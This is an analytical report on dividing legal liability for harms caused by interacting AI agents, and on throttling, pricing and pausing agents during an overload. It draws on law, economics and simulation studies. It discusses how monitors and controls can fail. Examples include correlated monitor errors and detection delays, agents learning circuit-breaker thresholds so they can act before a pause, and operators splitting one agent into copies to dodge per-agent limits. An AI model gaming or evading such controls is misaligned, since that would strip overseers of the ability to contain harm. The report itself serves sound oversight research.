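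Courts also lack most of the facts that the formula requires. For three injuries in sequence, it requires only three figures, all of which a court may be able to observe. For three agents acting at once, it requires a figure for each of the seven groups they can form, six of which never acted alone. An operator may be able to supply the missing figures by replaying the incident in simulation, but its opponents will dispute the setup. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge the same difficulty in asbestos cases, where a worker breathed in fibres from several firms over many years. They suggest using each group's estimated effect on the risk of disease instead.

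A precise share can also hide weak assumptions. Walter Mugdan, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, argues in *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* (2010) that the calculation of the railways' share was fundamentally flawed. One problem is that multiplying 19% of the area by 45% of the time assumes the site was always its final size, but the distributor worked on 3.8 acres at first and added the railways' 0.9 acres only for the last 13 years. Counting acres multiplied by years gives nearly 10% instead of 8.6%. The error is small here but would have mattered more if the added land had been larger.

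Finally, shares that add up to the loss can give each party too little reason to prevent it. B's presence adds $30,000 of harm, but its operator expects to pay only $11,667, so the operator would not spend $15,000 to keep B out of the overload. Ferey and Dehez accept that good incentives may require the defendants to pay more in total than the victim lost. Liability for negligence partly avoids this problem, because if only B's operator was careless, it is liable for the whole loss.

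### Missing records in chains of agents

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that current rules assume a single agent with a known developer. She considers a chain in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third, without any human having chosen the combination. She finds that three established doctrines fit this badly:

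- Product law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts, whereas here an agent chooses them while it runs.
- An employer's liability for its employees depends on authority to act, and that authority becomes hard to trace when the chain crosses from one company to another.
- Rules for joint wrongdoers require evidence of what each one contributed, and most systems keep no record of what passed between agents.

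Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs at every handoff, a standard identity that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

Missing records are a bigger problem under proportionate liability, which requires evidence of how much a company's agent contributed to the harm, than under joint and several liability, which requires evidence only that the agent took part. Courts could also put the burden of proof on whoever failed to keep the logs. The drug companies in *Sindell* had no better access to the facts than the victim, but an agent's operator usually has better access and can decide in advance to keep records, so there is a stronger case for making it prove that it wasn't responsible. Such a rule would also give operators a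 reason to keep logs if they expect the logs to clear them.

### The law in late 2026

European Union member states must adopt revised product liability rules by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products sold after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product and makes its developer liable for defects without proof of fault. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

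Under one provision directly relevant to emergent harm, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. So if an agent will predictably work alongside others, its developer can't rely only on testing it in isolation.

The directive has large gaps, however. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help most victims of an overloaded service. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says the same limit applies to a company that sells an agent under its own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear its agent's losses. The directive also excludes a business that only runs somebody else's agent, unless the business has substantially modified it.

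A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims who had to prove fault, including fault by operators, by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, which left such claims to national law. The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and argues for new rules. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups in the European Parliament are divided.

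Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm, and can point to the fault of others. B's operator could not excuse itself by saying that B chose to send the requests, but it could argue that there would have been no overload without A. When several companies' agents interact, the law's wording seems to deny the defence to all of the companies, although Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which one loses it. The law also doesn't specify how the companies share the damages.

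### Pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement

With pricing algorithms, dividing the harm may be easier than establishing liability. If margins at two petrol stations rise only when both use pricing software, a Shapley split assigns each station half of the overcharge. But US and EU rules on price-fixing require an agreement or some other coordination between competitors, and two programs that only react to each other's public prices may involve neither.

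Courts can easily assign liability when people use software to carry out a deal they have already made. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors by programming their algorithms to match. Liability is harder to assign when competitors share software without such a deal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected customers' claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. It held that the licences did not in themselves restrain competition. The customers did not claim that the program passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

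Pooled data was the central issue in the American government's 2024 case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement the government proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old. New York has since restricted software that coordinates rents between landlords. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry. Plaintiffs must still show a conspiracy or coercion, but their case can proceed without initial evidence that rules out independent action.

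These measures target a component that competitors share, much as a supervisor might target a shared base model. They do little about the German petrol stations if each station's program learned independently that a higher price would last. Since 2023, however, Germany's competition authority has been able to order changes in a market that works badly, even if no company has broken the law. Such an order can stop the overcharging, but it doesn't compensate motorists.

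American and EU law divide liability among cartel members very differently. In American federal cases, each member is liable for three times the whole loss, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that a member who pays has no claim against the others. This gives companies a strong reason to stay out of cartels, or to settle early if they join one, but it lets the plaintiffs decide who bears the loss. EU law lets a member who pays recover from the others according to their "relative responsibility". *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* argues that the Shapley value is the best way to calculate each member's share.

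### Paying victims without working out shares

Legislators can also avoid most of these disputes by naming one party that must always pay. International conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. For the overloaded service, legislators might name the company that runs it, which could easily turn away the 71st request. This gives the party best placed to prevent the harm the full incentive to do so. If the company then charges agents more at busy times, their operators also have a reason to send fewer requests at those times.

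The choice is harder when no one party controls the risk. The developer of a base model can fix a fault that affects every agent, but it can't see how many agents will use a service on a given evening. If the developer always pays, operators have less reason to be careful, unless the developer can recover money from them or restrict them by contract. Strict liability can also discourage useful products, which is partly why the judges in *Brown* rejected it for design defects in prescription drugs. The *Sindell* majority, however, had argued that liability encourages manufacturers to make safer products and that manufacturers can insure against the cost.

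Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of operators who can't pay for the harm they cause. An operator with only $5,000 to lose has little reason to prevent $40,000 of harm, but an insurer that expects to pay will charge more for a risky agent or insist on precautions. The insurer can also compensate the victim before the parties settle how to divide liability. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer does this and can then claim from whoever was responsible. But an insured operator may become careless, particularly if its premium doesn't depend on its record.

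Shared base models make insurance more expensive. If 100 operators each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, and the losses are independent, $4 million covers them in more than 99% of years. If one fault in a shared model causes all 100 losses together, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer needs $100 million in the year the fault occurs. Insurers may respond by excluding such faults, which would leave victims unprotected in the worst cases.

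A compensation fund can cover harm when the responsible party is insolvent or can't be identified. The EU directive allows member states to use such schemes when a victim can find nobody to pay. For oil spills, the shipowner and its insurer pay first, and an international fund covers some of the rest. Companies that receive oil by sea contribute to the fund in proportion to how much they receive, so nobody has to establish whose oil was on the ship.

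The weakness of a fund is that a careful contributor pays as much as a careless one of the same size. A levy of $364 on each of the 110 requests would raise the $40,000 and give operators some reason to send fewer. But it would charge as much for a harmless request at a quiet hour as for one during an overload. Even this levy would require a reliable count of each operator's requests.

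## Slowing or stopping agents while harm is building

During an overload, whoever can act, such as the company that runs the service, has to decide which requests to stop. Every excess request does the same harm, so the choice should depend on how much each request is worth to its sender.

### The right price for a request

Agents A, B and C again send 50, 30 and 30 requests to a service that can handle 70. Suppose A's requests are worth $500 each to its operator, and B's and C's are worth $200 each to theirs. Stopping any 40 requests prevents the full $40,000 of harm. Stopping 40 of A's requests costs its operator $20,000, while stopping 40 from B and C costs their operators $8,000 in total. The company should therefore slow B and C, although A has the largest Shapley share of the harm.

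The company probably doesn't know what each request is worth, but it can find out by charging for them. At any price below $200, the agents still send all 110. At a price between $200 and $500, only A's 50 remain, leaving room for 20 more requests worth $4,000. At exactly $200, A sends all 50, while B and C do equally well whether or not they send theirs, so the service can admit 20 of their requests, fill its capacity, and collect $14,000.

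This price is far below $1,000, the marginal effect of a request during the overload. If the price were $1,000, operators would send no requests, because none is worth that much to its sender, and they would give up $29,000 worth of requests that the service could have handled. If they sent all 110 requests anyway, the charges would total $110,000, nearly three times the harm. The price should reflect the marginal effect at the load it is meant to produce. That effect jumps from zero to $1,000 at 70 requests, so any price between those amounts is consistent with it. Which of these prices fills the service exactly depends on how much the requests are worth to their senders.

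A price also favours whoever can pay. A hospital's agent may have a smaller budget than an advertiser's, so the company might want to reserve some capacity for urgent work.

### Taxing the risk that a transaction adds

Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, proposed a tax on loans between banks that follows the same principle. They start from the system's expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying each bank's probability of default by its DebtRank (the share of the system's value that its failure would damage), adding up the results and multiplying by the system's total value. Then

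tax = rate × (expected loss with the new loan − expected loss without it), or zero if the loan adds no risk

A bank that wants to borrow asks the central bank for a quote for each possible lender and chooses the one with the lowest total of interest and tax. In Austrian data, the risk added by loans of the same size differed by a factor of up to a thousand.

Poledna and Thurner tested the tax in 10,000 runs of a simulated economy with 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households. They set the rate at 2% of the added loss and compared the results with those of a flat 0.2% tax on every loan between banks.

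| | Largest cascades of bank failures | Lending between banks |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | Up to 20 banks | Normal |
| Flat tax | About the same | Much lower |
| Tax on added risk | Less than half as large | About normal |

The tax on added risk made the system safer by changing who lent to whom, not by reducing lending. When Poledna and Thurner raised its rate to 100% of the added loss, the system became even safer, but lending fell sharply. A later mathematical analysis, *Incentivizing Resilience in Financial Networks* (2016), also found that a flat tax reduces lending but has only a marginal effect on risk.

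The simulated central bank has data on every loan and every bank's capital, and the simulated failures spread through those loans. Few supervisors would have this advantage. A company could collect similar data about agents on its own platform, but nobody has such data for agents that belong to different companies.

A service could copy the scheme by charging each request for the harm it adds on arrival. The first 70 requests would be free and every later one would cost $1,000, so nobody would send a request after the 70th. But the free requests would go to whoever came first. If B and C arrived before A, 40 of A's requests would go unsent, and the operators would lose $20,000 worth of requests instead of $8,000.

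### Rate control in computer networks

Engineers faced the overload problem on the early internet. In October 1986, the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers were resending data lost in the congestion, which made it worse. In 1988, Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, published a remedy in which each sender gradually raises its rate while its data arrives and halves the rate when some goes missing.

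This method requires no attribution, because a sender doesn't need to know who else is using the connection or who overloaded it. Senders in similar positions end up with roughly equal rates, so A, B and C would each get about 23 requests through. Those 70 requests would be worth $21,000 to the operators, compared with $29,000 if the service charged $200. Rate control therefore prevents the overload but gives too little capacity to the agent with the most valuable work.

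In the 1990s the economists Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian proposed an auction to solve this second problem. Each packet would carry a bid, and a congested network would accept the packets with the highest bids and charge each one the highest rejected bid. The overloaded service would charge $200. Internet providers mostly chose fixed monthly fees instead, which customers find easier to predict. Software agents may be better suited to such auctions because they can bid thousands of times an hour within a budget that a person sets once.

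Most online services that agents use have a cruder control, a fixed limit on requests per minute from each account. It takes little computation and works quickly, but it does not adjust for how busy the service is or how valuable a request is. A limit low enough for the busiest hour leaves capacity unused the rest of the time.

### Pausing the whole market

A circuit breaker temporarily halts all trading when prices move too far. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of trading agents built on language models, describes its purpose as giving information time to spread and perhaps preventing panic selling. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Nobody has to identify a culprit first, which is valuable when prices are collapsing within minutes.

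The drawback is that traders may rush to sell before a pause traps them. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model that this rush can make prices more volatile and a pause more likely. This seems to have happened in China in January 2016. A new rule there paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January shares fell 5% soon after the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, in its first week of use.

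The American exchanges paused trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group that reviewed those days reported little sign of a rush beforehand. Its members had helped design the rule, so they weren't impartial. But the wider gap between the American thresholds also gives traders less reason to panic at the first one. Neither case is conclusive, because nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without the rule.

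AI agents could rush in the same way if they learn where the threshold is. A control that tightens gradually gives them less reason to. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers that start with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular fast-moving agents and end with a pause on all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents and one group taking over a resource. Reid and colleagues recommend similar tiers, along with a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, so that people and other agents have time to respond. They add that when agents belong to several organisations, no one organisation can reach the whole system. The power to pause all the agents would have to come from the shared platform or from an agreement made in advance.

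### Experiments with attribution and throttling

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) is the most direct attempt to throttle agents according to their responsibility. The conference paper reports that the method prevented collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested. But its results table has no comparison with untreated agents, and the average reward for 50 agents ranges from about 4 to 240 with no obvious pattern.

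A longer version, Alqithami's *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), is much more informative. The agents are small programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. In one game they request shares of a limited resource, and in the other they decide how much to contribute to a common fund. The system works as follows:

1. Log each agent's actions and rewards.
2. Raise an alarm when a measure of harm, such as inequality or excess load, has drifted far enough above normal.
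3. Trace statistical links back from the harmful events to earlier actions, giving less weight to longer chains, and turn the results into shares of responsibility that add up to one.
4. Reduce the rewards of the most responsible agents. If that fails, restrict what they can do, and finally weaken their links to other agents.

The experiments tested the first two responses in step 4 but not the last. In 87,480 runs under 324 sets of conditions, the system reduced rule violations in 96% of those sets, with a median reduction of 11.9%. Results for 50 agents in the resource game, where a violation means taking close to the maximum amount, show which parts of the system mattered.

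| Method | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Untreated agents | 75.4% |
| Alarms only | 75.4% |
| Lower rewards only | 75.4% |
| Restrictions on responsible agents only | 62.7% |
| Full system | 62.6% |
| Full system without attribution | 75.4% |
| Same hard limit on every agent | 0% |

Reducing rewards achieved nothing, although Alqithami concludes that such penalties are enough. The targeted restrictions, which depended on attribution, did help. But a hard limit on all agents eliminated violations without attribution. It was bound to do so because it made the forbidden action impossible, but the result is still a fair argument for a general limit where large requests are never worthwhile. In the three-agent example, they are worthwhile because A's requests are the most valuable.

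The system's slightly higher social welfare score only reflects its lower violation rate. In these runs, each method's score is almost exactly 2.6 minus 0.2 times its violation rate, and 0.2 is the fine for a violation. The system also reduced violations less as the number of agents grew, and by only 1.5% with 500 agents and no malicious ones.

When Alqithami made some agents malicious, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 177 steps. With 10% of agents malicious, the system's top suspect was correct in 97% of the cases in which the system produced a score. This accuracy is encouraging for finding attackers, but less relevant to an overload in which every agent behaves reasonably.

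Charging agents for harm can also fail if they don't change their behavior in response. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of five to ten agents. When they made the agents bear the full expected harm of their transactions, total welfare fell from 262 to −67, while the average estimated chance that a transaction was harmful stayed the same. The agents followed fixed scripts, so they could not adapt to the charge. An operator should check that its agents respond to charges before relying on them. Aiersilan and Savitt also tested a rule that froze agents whose transactions looked too harmful, and found that setting the threshold too low destroyed much of the system's value.

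Limits on each agent may do little when the number of agents can grow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated language-model traders reacting to a headline. Splitting each agent's sales into smaller parts raised the number of agents needed to crash the market, but the market still crashed in every run with 400 or more agents. Giving the agents five different investor personalities had a similar effect. With 200 agents, the market crashed in only 4% of runs, but with 400 it crashed in all of them. A deeper market could absorb more selling, so a sensible limit would apply to the agents' combined sales and depend on the market's depth.

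Agents can also restrain one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents shared a simulated fishery and could vote to fine overfishing, transfer resources or expel a member. When fish were abundant, these powers raised the share of groups in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the catch could not support all five, a shortage that throttling can't remove.

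These are all simulations. *Agentic Trading* noted in May 2026 that research still lacked studies of the combined effect of large numbers of trading agents on a market.

### How throttling can make things worse

Late information can make a controller overreact. Suppose the company's load figures are a minute old. The controller sees 110 requests per minute and cuts 40. The next figure still shows 110, so it cuts another 40, and only 30 remain. It then sees spare capacity and lets too many requests back in. Making smaller cuts, or waiting for each cut to show up in the data, would prevent this but leave the service overloaded for longer.

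Nagaraj and Lee give a condition for when control is fast enough:

time to detect + time to react < time until the harm gets out of hand

In their example of a coding agent, monitors check once a second and take about 46 seconds to detect a problem. The controls take another half second to work, and the agent would breach its limits after 100 seconds. The numbers are illustrative, but frequent checks matter because detection time is proportional to the interval between them. They recommend monitoring what agents attempt to do as well as what happens, because when a throttle is working, outcomes alone don't show that it is still needed.

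Adding monitors, like adding voters, helps only up to a limit if they make similar mistakes. By the formula in Nagaraj and Lee, if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the monitors' average error cannot fall below half that of a single monitor, however many are added.

A limit that applies to everyone at once can make a shock worse. If a service rejects all requests for a minute and tells every agent to retry in 60 seconds, all the retries arrive together. Giving each agent a random waiting time spreads the retries out. Pauses can also remove information that other participants need. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, and traders had difficulty pricing funds whose underlying shares were not trading.

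Operators can avoid a limit on each agent by running more agents. With a limit of 20 requests each, A, B and C send 60 in total and cause no harm. If A's operator replaces A with five copies that send 10 each, the total rises to 90 and the harm to $20,000. Internet users can similarly gain an advantage by opening several connections, because rate control roughly equalises rates between connections rather than between users. Charging per request or limiting each operator's total requests removes this advantage.

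Stopping an agent may cost far more than the value of its own work if other agents depend on it. Suppose A's 50 requests are useless without data that ten of C's requests fetch. Stopping those ten appears to cost $2,000, the same as stopping any other ten of C's, but it also wastes $25,000 worth of A's work. If A's operator pays C's operator for the data, C's operator has a reason to bid more for those requests. Otherwise, the company needs a record of which agents depend on which.

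When dangerous agents are rare, most alarms about them will be false, just as most warnings of bank failure are. Slowing an agent before stopping it therefore makes sense, unless the possible harm is severe or impossible to undo.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, no control that operates while agents are running can reduce the risk of an irreversible event. If such an event occurs at an average rate of Λ per day, the probability of at least one in T days is

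1 − e^(−Λ × T)

At one event per 1,000 days, this gives a 31% chance of at least one event within a year, however many monitors there are and however quickly they can stop an agent. Only removing the dangerous action in advance lowers the rate. Nagaraj and Lee cite trading desks that block oversized orders before they reach the exchange, because nobody can undo a trade once it has gone through.

The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that the event takes no time and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agents, not on anything a controller does while they run. Simulations by Nagaraj and Lee confirm the formula, but they generate the events independently of the controls, so they do not test the assumption.

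In practice, throttling often does affect the rate of disasters. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands a day, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying something irreplaceable. Over 100 days, the risk is 63%. Halving the number of commands reduces it to 39%, even if monitoring never gives advance warning of a disaster. There may also be warning signs. Nagaraj and Lee allow for agents to enter a bad state in which disaster is more likely, but assume that no control can end that state. An operator can end it by switching off an agent that is behaving strangely.

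Many irreversible actions also take time to become final. A bank can hold a payment for an hour, and a database can keep deleted records for a week. Nagaraj and Lee accept that their result doesn't hold when there is such a delay, and that control becomes more effective as the delay grows beyond the time needed to detect and react. They count adding a delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. But a delay helps only if someone checks the action before it becomes final, so this kind of prevention depends on monitoring.

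The assumption is most plausible for a single instantaneous act, such as publishing a secret. Larger disasters often happen in many irreversible steps, and a controller may still be able to stop the later ones. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody could simply reverse the trades, but if the losses had built up evenly, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.
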